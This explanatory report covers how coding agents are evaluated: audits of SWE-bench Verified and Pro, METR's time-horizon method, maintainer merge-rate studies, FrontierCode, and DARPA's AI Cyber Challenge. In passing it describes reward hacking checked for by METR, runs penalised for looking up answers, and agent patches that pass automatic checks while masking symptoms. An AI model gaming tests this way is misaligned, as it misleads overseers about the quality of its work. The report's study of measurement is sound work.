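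The two problems make each other worse. An unfair test should lower every model's score equally, but a model that has seen the original repair can pass it anyway, so a higher score near the top of the table may reflect better memory. Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Denain's analysis, now has the label "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

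OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its makers had aimed for longer, more realistic tasks from both private and public code, and OpenAI had found far less contamination in it. The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit that followed.

An automatic filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Agents built on Codex then investigated each flagged task several times with access to its code, and a researcher, who made the final judgment, found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

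The faults were of four kinds, and they do not all push the score in the same direction.

| Fault | How it might look in the invoice task | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests call a function named `shop_local_date`, which the issue never mentions | Too low: sound patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests also expect a new date format on receipts, which the developer changed in the same pull request | Too low: sound patches fail |
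| Low-coverage tests | Every test date is in January | Too high: the five-hour patch passes |
| Misleading prompt | The issue asks for the customer's time zone, but the tests expect the shop's | Too low for agents that do as the issue says |

Reviewers differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review chose it in 4.1%. Both figures may be low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, and tests that are too lenient are harder for a filter to catch because they produce passes rather than failures.

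Models must therefore have passed many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones. Lenient tests explain at most about 69 of those. In the remaining 36 or more, a model passed a test that was unfair or contradicted the task's instructions, either by guessing the missing detail from the style of the surrounding code or by having seen the answer. The agent-assisted count leaves a similar remainder of about 26.

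Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, that would account for at most 34 of the 57 points, so at least 23 points came from tasks that neither review judged broken. Models clearly got better at this work in those eight months, but the benchmark does not show how much better, and it is a poor guide to which of two models near 80% is better.

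OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, since issues and pull requests were not written for that purpose. OpenAI sells coding agents and has an interest in how people measure them, but here it was discrediting a benchmark on which the leading models had just made large gains.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Even a sound benchmark of this kind is useful only over a limited range of difficulty. A score of 80% on fifteen-minute repairs is little evidence that a model can do a job that takes a week, and once most models score near the top, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. METR instead measures ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

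METR uses tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the same tasks as fast as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5, so one very slow person raises the geometric mean less. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

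Next it puts a model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. It uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

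P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of b = 1 has a 1 / (1 + 2/8) = 0.8 chance of completing a two-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. The table also shows a steeper curve with the same 50% horizon.

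| Time a skilled person needs | Chance of success, b = 1 | Chance of success, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 98% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 6% |

Both agents would appear at the same point on METR's best-known chart, but a company that wanted 95% reliability could give the first agent tasks of about 25 minutes and the second tasks of nearly two hours. At 99% reliability, the lengths are about 5 minutes and 48 minutes. Small errors in the slope therefore have little effect on the 50% horizon but a very large effect on the horizon at the high reliability a company would want before it let an agent merge unreviewed code.

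METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that it would need about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken (METR, 2026). If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. SWE-bench Pro, with 30% of its tasks broken, could not be used to measure a 99% horizon.

### The trend up to November 2026

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of the models it could still run. The first five rows below come from that revision. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote while on METR's staff.

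| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

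In January 2026, Cotra had forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. She also did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the newest models were solving nearly every task in the set. With so few failures, it was hard to tell from the data whether the horizon was 6 hours or 60. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

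*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's updated results. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some of the models' abilities were still growing exponentially.

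How fast the horizon appears to grow depends on the start date. On the 228-task set, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days for models since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth a year. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks, and the older set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period from 2023.

The November tests also included work that a computer cannot easily score, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

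*MIT Technology Review* suggests an explanation. Companies have improved their models' coding largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a program can check each attempt immediately, but badly when success is hard to define or takes months to appear, as with the choice of a research direction. If so, machine-scored tests would be biased toward the work models do best, because companies can train models on the same kinds of tasks that a computer can score. Repairing the invoice date is such a task, but deciding whether the billing system should store times differently is not, because nobody will know for a year if the decision was good.

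### How firm the numbers are

Estimates for the newest models depend on the long tasks, which were the weakest part of the 228-task set. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Changing the tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the revision, while that of a later GPT-4 version fell by 57%.

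Time horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) explains that the logistic fit is very sensitive to how models perform on the easiest tasks. A few failures there flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Reasonable alternatives to this fit would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and double some of the 80% horizons. Applied in full to the invented agent with b = 1, those corrections would reduce its 50% horizon from 8 hours to about 5 and raise its 80% horizon from 2 hours to about 4. This would be encouraging for anyone deciding how much work to delegate, because the 80% horizon is more practical for that decision than METR's headline 50% horizon.

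*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. Those who failed might have needed much longer, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. An error that grew with task length would affect it. This could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

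Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve instead of the straight line METR assumes. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within that range, so the chart probably overstates progress in those years. Outside that range, the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to METR's straight line, and current models have horizons well above 30 minutes.

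The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. The claim that public models can do tasks several times longer than a year ago would hold under nearly all these corrections, but a claim that one model's horizon is 12 hours and another's is 9 would not.

### What METR warns against

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a skilled person would need for a task, as in the earlier comparison with Claude Code's 45-second turns. People often read them as how long an agent can work unattended, which METR rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

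A 2-hour horizon means a model succeeds on about half of its attempts across tasks of that length, but its chance on any one task may be far from 50%. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore mostly reflects which tasks it could do, and only partly luck. Retries, which looked so powerful in the earlier five-step calculation, help with the mixed third but not with the third that always fails.

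The people METR hires are also new to each task, so they resemble a new employee or a freelancer more than someone who has maintained the same system for years. That maintainer might fix in twenty minutes what takes a newcomer three hours. An agent's horizon is therefore likely to be shorter than the published one when it is measured in the hours a project's own staff would need.

METR counts only tasks that can't be split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, but fixing a series of faults, each of which appears only after the previous one is fixed, may be one long task. Extrapolating to months is riskier still, because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while people who spend months on a project mostly work with others. METR doubts that anyone can say much about what a model with a horizon of months or years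 could do.

METR's tasks are cleaner than paid work. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole product rather than only whether it passed automatic checks. In a related study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

### What the tests settle in advance

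Each SWE-bench task comes with a merged repair, which shows that somebody has already decided that the issue is a real fault, that it deserves attention and that a patch can fix it. In the invoice example, the agent would never have to consider whether the accountants wanted universal time. The benchmark covers diagnosis, the patch and the automatic tests, but involves no reviewer, release or customer.

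The agent also can't ask the developer questions, which can make it look worse than it is, since one question would have supplied the name `get_annotation` or revealed the two faults missing from the description. But the benchmark builders also tried to remove vague tasks, which can make an agent look better than it is, because in real use it has to notice when a complaint is ambiguous. Brand and Denain point out that clear issues with an agreed solution are a biased sample of the problems engineers deal with.

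In these tests, the agent works on a copy of the code that the evaluator discards afterwards, so its mistakes affect no one. A patch that would have corrupted a year of invoices loses one point, the same as a patch that does nothing. The score therefore measures how often the agent fails, but not how much harm each failure would cause, how soon anyone would notice, or whether a rollback would undo the damage.

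A high score is evidence of an agent's capability, but not of what its users permit it to do or how often they interrupt it in daily work. The evaluator sets the same permissions for every agent in these tests, and no one has to approve an agent's actions during a run. That would put every agent at L5 on the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whether its ordinary users let it merge code or make it ask before each command.

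When an agent solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks, the evaluator can use hidden tests to identify the fifth of its patches that are wrong. The agent's owner has no such tests for a new issue unless somebody writes them, and the agent that misread the issue may be the one writing them. Since all the patches look finished, a person or a program has to find the wrong ones before they reach customers.

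## Tests scored by maintainers: would the patch be merged?

In an open-source project, a maintainer usually does that checking, and maintainers want more from a patch than the right output. A patch may correct the invoice date but also duplicate a time-zone function already in the billing code, or reformat six unrelated files. The maintainer sends it back even though it passes every test. METR tried to measure how often this happens by paying maintainers to review agents' patches one at a time. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards so that a computer could apply them to any number of patches.

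### Reviewers who did not know the author

METR made a first attempt in 2025, when its own staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 tasks. For the larger study of March 2026, it cold-emailed maintainers and recruited four, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

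The patches came from existing benchmark runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests were rejecting sound work. It also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

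The work was close to ordinary review. The maintainers read each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the project restored to its state at the time of the issue. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their main reason for doing so. To make allowances for the agents, METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to include proper ones. But METR could not run continuous integration on such old code, so the maintainers had no automatic test results or style checks.

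### What the 68% baseline does to the results

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged every one of them. A refusal from these reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is

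34% / 68% = 50%.

The benchmark score needs no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the benchmark's tests. Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

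The baseline has only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. If the true rate were 55%, the 34% in the example would become 62%, and if it were 81%, it would become 42%. The average gap could grow or shrink by several points, but it would not disappear.

Strict reviewing does not explain the gap either. The maintainers' objections to the human patches were mostly about finishing touches, and on average they rated these patches 90% of the way to mergeable. METR therefore tried a lower bar, counting any patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches passed, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

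METR also assumed that a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed the tests. That assumption looks doubtful because OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct patches. METR checked 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. But with so small a sample, the real rate could be as high as about 19%, so the agents' true merge rates may be somewhat higher than METR's figures.

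### Why maintainers refused patches that passed

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The most serious was a failure of *core functionality*, where the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs of its own. The five-hour invoice patch would be in this group. Other patches *broke other code*, as a date fix would if it broke the monthly sales report. The mildest reason was *code quality*, which covered verbose code and code that didn't follow the project's conventions.

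The mix of reasons for failure changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. Test results alone would not have shown that difference, since GPT-5 passed on 61 of the 95 issues and Sonnet 4.5 on 63.

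METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of mergeable work, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It also notes that each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. The study therefore doesn't compare agents and people fairly. A single attempt is still close to the right condition for judging how far an agent gets without people, because a reviewer's comments are human help.

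The lack of CI is more of a problem, because in a working project an automatic style check might have sent some of these patches back to the agent before anyone saw them. The study therefore probably makes unaided agents look a little worse than they were. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human patches, which would raise the baseline and widen the gap. The study covers only one benchmark and one harness.

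The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, so its data cannot show whether the gap between test scores and merge rates has since narrowed or closed. Test scores rose faster than adjusted merge rates by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls the evidence for a widening gap weak.

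METR's earlier study doesn't help measure the trend because its tasks were much larger. Its human-written patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench Verified sample.

### Writing the maintainer's judgment down

Repeating METR's study on a new model requires hiring maintainers again. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition avoids this. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 projects that they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each task, much of it on specifying what a patch must do before they would merge it. Cognition can then apply these criteria to every new model.

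The instructions to the agent are deliberately short, about a third the length of those in SWE-bench Pro. They come with the project's guidelines on tests and style, and the agent has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

The maintainer marks each criterion as *blocking* or *non-blocking*. The maintainer would refuse a patch that fails a blocking criterion, for example because it gives a wrong result, performs poorly or makes changes outside the task. Failing a non-blocking criterion, such as readability, would not necessarily stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch *passes*, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

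| What the maintainer looks for | How FrontierCode checks it | How it might apply to the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The right behaviour | Runs hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the agent's choice of names | A sound patch can pass whatever it calls its date function |
| A clean build | Runs the project's own build and style commands | A patch that does not compile fails |
| Meaningful tests | Runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail | A test of a sale at noon fails this check, because the old code already dated that sale correctly |
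| Restraint | Limits which files, and how many lines, the patch may change | A patch that also rewrites the customer database fails |
| Code quality | Has a model grade the patch against a written standard | A second copy of an existing time-zone function loses marks |

The check on the agent's own tests addresses a problem that METR set aside when it told its reviewers to overlook missing tests. An agent can easily write a test that passes before and after the repair and so detects nothing. Running the test on the unfixed code exposes this with little extra work, but it shows only that the test detects the reported fault. If the agent subtracts five hours and tests a sale at 8 p.m. on 3 March, its test fails on the old code, as it should, but the patch is still wrong in July, and the maintainer's hidden tests have to catch that error.

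### The LOG_WARNING task

One published task, from a C++ tool for working with JSON Schema (a format for describing data), shows how far the criteria go beyond output. The program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wants all of them to go through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function should add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error (the channel for messages about problems), even when the user has not asked for detailed output.

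Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function and found the warnings, but it consistently mishandled those that run over several lines, sending the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and printing the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compares output cannot detect the difference. But the maintainer's blocking criteria required the whole message to go through the new function, so Opus 4.8 scored zero.

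The maintainer objected because the patch could cause a problem when the code is next changed. If somebody later alters `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. Nothing is wrong with the program today, so a reasonable reviewer might have merged the patch with a comment, but one who expects to maintain the code for years might well refuse it.

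### The scores, version by version

Cognition has changed the benchmark twice since June 2026, so scores from different versions do not form a trend. Within the first version, scores also depend heavily on which tasks are included. Lu and colleagues report scores for the 50 hardest tasks (Diamond), the 100 hardest (Main) and all 150 (Extended). Each model attempts every task five times at each available reasoning-length setting, and the published score is the average at its best setting.

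| Version | Tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (June 2026) | Hardest 50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | Hardest 100 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0 | All 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.0 | All 150 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.8% |
| 1.1 | Revised set | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 1.1 | Revised set | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| 2.0 (October 2026) | New set | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
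| 2.0 | New set | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| 2.0 | New set | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

Opus 4.8's score of 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks drew the most attention. The newsletter Latent Space compared it with scores above 50% on benchmarks like SWE-bench and took it as a sign that coding is much less "solved" than popular benchmarks imply. But the three task sets overlap, so the scores on the easier tasks can be calculated from the published ones. If Opus 4.8 ran at the same setting throughout, it scored about 55% on the 50 tasks of medium difficulty and about 87% on the 50 easiest. The low headline figure is therefore largely due to the choice of tasks. It is also imprecise, since Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 6.3%, amounts to three or four tasks out of 50.

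On 30 June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8%, with a pass rate of 57.6%. Failed patches score zero, so the patches that passed averaged about 93% (53.8 / 57.6). Sonnet 5 therefore lost nearly all of its missing points for failing blocking criteria and very few for style. Cognition warned in the same post that coming adjustments to the benchmark might change the rankings slightly.

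Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the revision that followed. It reports only the 100-task and 150-task sets, so it has no counterpart to the 13.4%. Comparing that number with Opus 5.5's 54.6% would be misleading, because the higher score comes from an easier set of tasks. Version 1.1 also distinguishes legitimate use of the internet from looking up the answer, and it gives zero to runs that Cognition flags for unfair use. The models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Cognition's Devin, which also affects their scores.

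Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the latest version, is much harder than version 1.1. It takes its tasks from 55% more projects and adds security patches and performance work. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. All eight models that Cognition ran on both versions scored lower on 2.0, and the gap between the best and worst grew from 11 points to 28.

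Many of the new criteria test what Cognition calls *thoroughness*, meaning that the agent meets conditions the instructions do not state but a careful programmer would infer. If the reported bug also exists in related code, the agent should fix it in both places. In the billing software, that could mean correcting the date on credit notes when the shopkeeper complained only about invoices. OpenAI's auditors counted hidden tests for unstated requirements as a fault in SWE-bench Pro. The two positions are compatible if the tests cover only requirements an agent could work out from the code, which would include the credit notes but not an arbitrary function name. Somebody still has to decide for each task which requirements an agent can fairly be expected to infer.

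In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the best result in the company's comparison and 3.6 points above Opus 5.5's October score. The model's pass rate must be at least as high as its score, so roughly half or more of its patches on these tasks met every blocking criterion. This proportion should not be applied to ordinary issues, because Cognition built the tasks to be hard. Results also varied widely between tasks in the first version, where Opus 4.8's ranged from 13% to about 87% depending on which fifty tasks were considered.

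### How far to trust the measure

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Devin, and a benchmark on which every model falls well short supports its view that building a good coding agent is still difficult. It also chooses the tasks and keeps them private, so it could tune its own products to them. However, outside maintainers wrote the criteria, and the rankings don't look rigged in Cognition's favour. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI lead the table. SWE-2, whose name suggests it is one of Cognition's own models, ranked third of eight on version 1.1 and sixth on the harder version that Cognition then adopted.

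Keeping the tasks private protects against the contamination that ruined SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed problems in SWE-bench Pro. Latent Space noted that one programmer soon questioned how much the scores vary and whether anyone could reproduce them. Cognition's main evidence of quality is an 81% reduction in errors. Lu and colleagues describe this in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassification errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks". Outsiders cannot check either version. Cognition does let other model developers run the evaluation, so they can contest their own scores, but everyone else must rely on Cognition's word.

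A second objection is that a model does some of the grading. It judges code quality, and in complex tasks it also rewrites the hidden tests, or even the application code, to fit the names the agent chose. This avoids unfairly failing a patch for not using the name `get_annotation`, but a model that adapts tests to a patch could also hide a real fault. Cognition prefers ordinary tests wherever they are sufficient. The developer who wrote each task tries to get a passing score with deliberately bad work, then writes a different kind of valid solution to check whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The developer must also produce four solutions of differing quality so that the team can check that better work scores higher. These precautions are sensible, but answering the objection would require knowing how often the grading model agrees with a maintainer who reads the same patch, and Lu and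 colleagues do not publish that figure.

The main difficulty is that maintainers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own past decisions. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged. FrontierCode has a similar but less visible problem. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding unhandled cases in the merged code. In one task, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project. The benchmark may therefore require better work than the same maintainers normally accept, in which case some patches that score zero would have been merged.

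A strict standard can still rank models fairly if it is the same for all of them. The LOG_WARNING criterion applies equally to every model, whether or not another maintainer would have insisted on it. But calling a patch "mergeable" is a claim about what people would do, and a fair ranking doesn't establish that. METR could measure its reviewers' inconsistency because it gave them human patches to judge, while Lu and colleagues report no such baseline. If ordinary contributors' patches scored 70% on version 2.0, METR's adjustment would raise Fable 5.2's score from 49.1% to 70%. If they scored 95%, the adjusted score would be 52%.

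## Tests that cover more than the patch: security repair, builds and outages

SWE-bench and FrontierCode both start from a request that a person has already written. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven systems had to search real software for security flaws themselves, prove that each flaw existed and repair it. Their makers could not intervene once the round had begun.

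### How the AI Cyber Challenge judged a patch

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the contest's rules and results in *SoK*. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team, and several others work at Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organize the contest.

The final lasted about 143 hours. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in open-source projects written in C or Java, such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. They modeled most of the flaws on old bugs but wrote new versions, so that a language model could not just recall the repair. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credit for language models. A system had 12 hours to examine a whole codebase or 6 hours to examine a recent change to one.

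The systems had to support a claimed flaw with a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems also earned 1 point for correctly judging whether an automatic security warning was genuine, and up to 7 for linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw. Points for a proof or a patch fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

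The proof serves as a fail-to-pass test, except that the system has to produce it. The organizers tested each patch against their own proofs of the flaw and every proof of it from all seven teams, because a team might repair only the path that its own input used. They also ran functional tests on each patch. Afterwards they checked the submitted patches by hand, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one of the repair systems.

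The invoice fault would have gone undetected in this contest, because a wrong date does not cause a crash. Full autonomy was practical partly because the organizers had limited the contest to faults that a program can recognize.

Wrong answers cost surprisingly little. The organizers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time kept 94% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time kept 87%. The organizers chose this curve to encourage experiments. A maintainer who had to read all those submissions would probably want a much steeper one.

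### What the seven systems found and repaired

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. The patched flaws were 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

These totals combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do. The winner, Atlantis, correctly linked a proof to a patch 34 times, which suggests that it repaired a little over half of the planted flaws by itself. It finished with 393 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up.

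Atlantis gained much of that lead because it kept running. The second- and third-place systems, from the companies Trail of Bits and Theori, were close to Atlantis early on but stopped working partway through. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources. A fourth scored badly on patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. In ordinary use, an engineer would restart a system that had stopped within minutes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have ranked among the top three.

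DARPA gives the average time to submit a patch as 45 minutes and the average cost per task as about $152. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" is any success, including a proof or a correctly judged warning, so $152 is not the average cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 per patched flaw, counting the 43 planted flaws they patched and the 11 real ones for which DARPA credits them with patches. This figure is pessimistic because seven teams were paying to search the same code, but it is closer than $152 to what a buyer would want to know.

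Every team found at least one real flaw, meaning one that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which 12 were patched.

### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

To see how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ready-made proof of each one and let it write patches. Two reviewers found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, which left 33 of the 63 flaws repaired. A simpler agent built for security repairs did worse, with 26 of its 57 passing patches wrong.

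Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing its cause. When a program looped forever, for example, the agent would cap the number of repetitions and leave the faulty condition in place. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but missed another. A few changed the program's behaviour: one patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour. Reviewing the patches took two person-weeks, while the models cost about $340.

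About 84% of Atlantis's patches and 79% of the Trail of Bits system's were judged accurate, compared with 32% of Theori's. Theori's figure was low mostly because its system submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges, so it reflects a submission strategy more than the quality of a typical repair.

Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet make similar mistakes on hard cases. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and changed nothing else, and both models had low success rates. They conclude that highly automated repair pipelines are at present more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six flaws chosen for their difficulty,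 and the researchers also deliberately varied how correct and complete the models' information was. The trials are better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of how often an ordinary security patch will be wrong.

### The systems after the contest

All seven teams released their code, but hardly anyone else could run it. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that each system depended on the contest's cloud service, which the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis also needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. *OSS-CRS* presents a common framework that runs on local machines. After the researchers moved Atlantis onto it, the system found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

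After the contest, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database SQLite. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA paid out $830,000 of this. Operators of power, water and similar systems were slower to take part. Theori had agreements with fewer than five of them, and one of its researchers blamed red tape and a reluctance to adopt new technology. The teams also had to teach their systems to write reports that people could read, because in the contest the reports had gone only to a scoring program.

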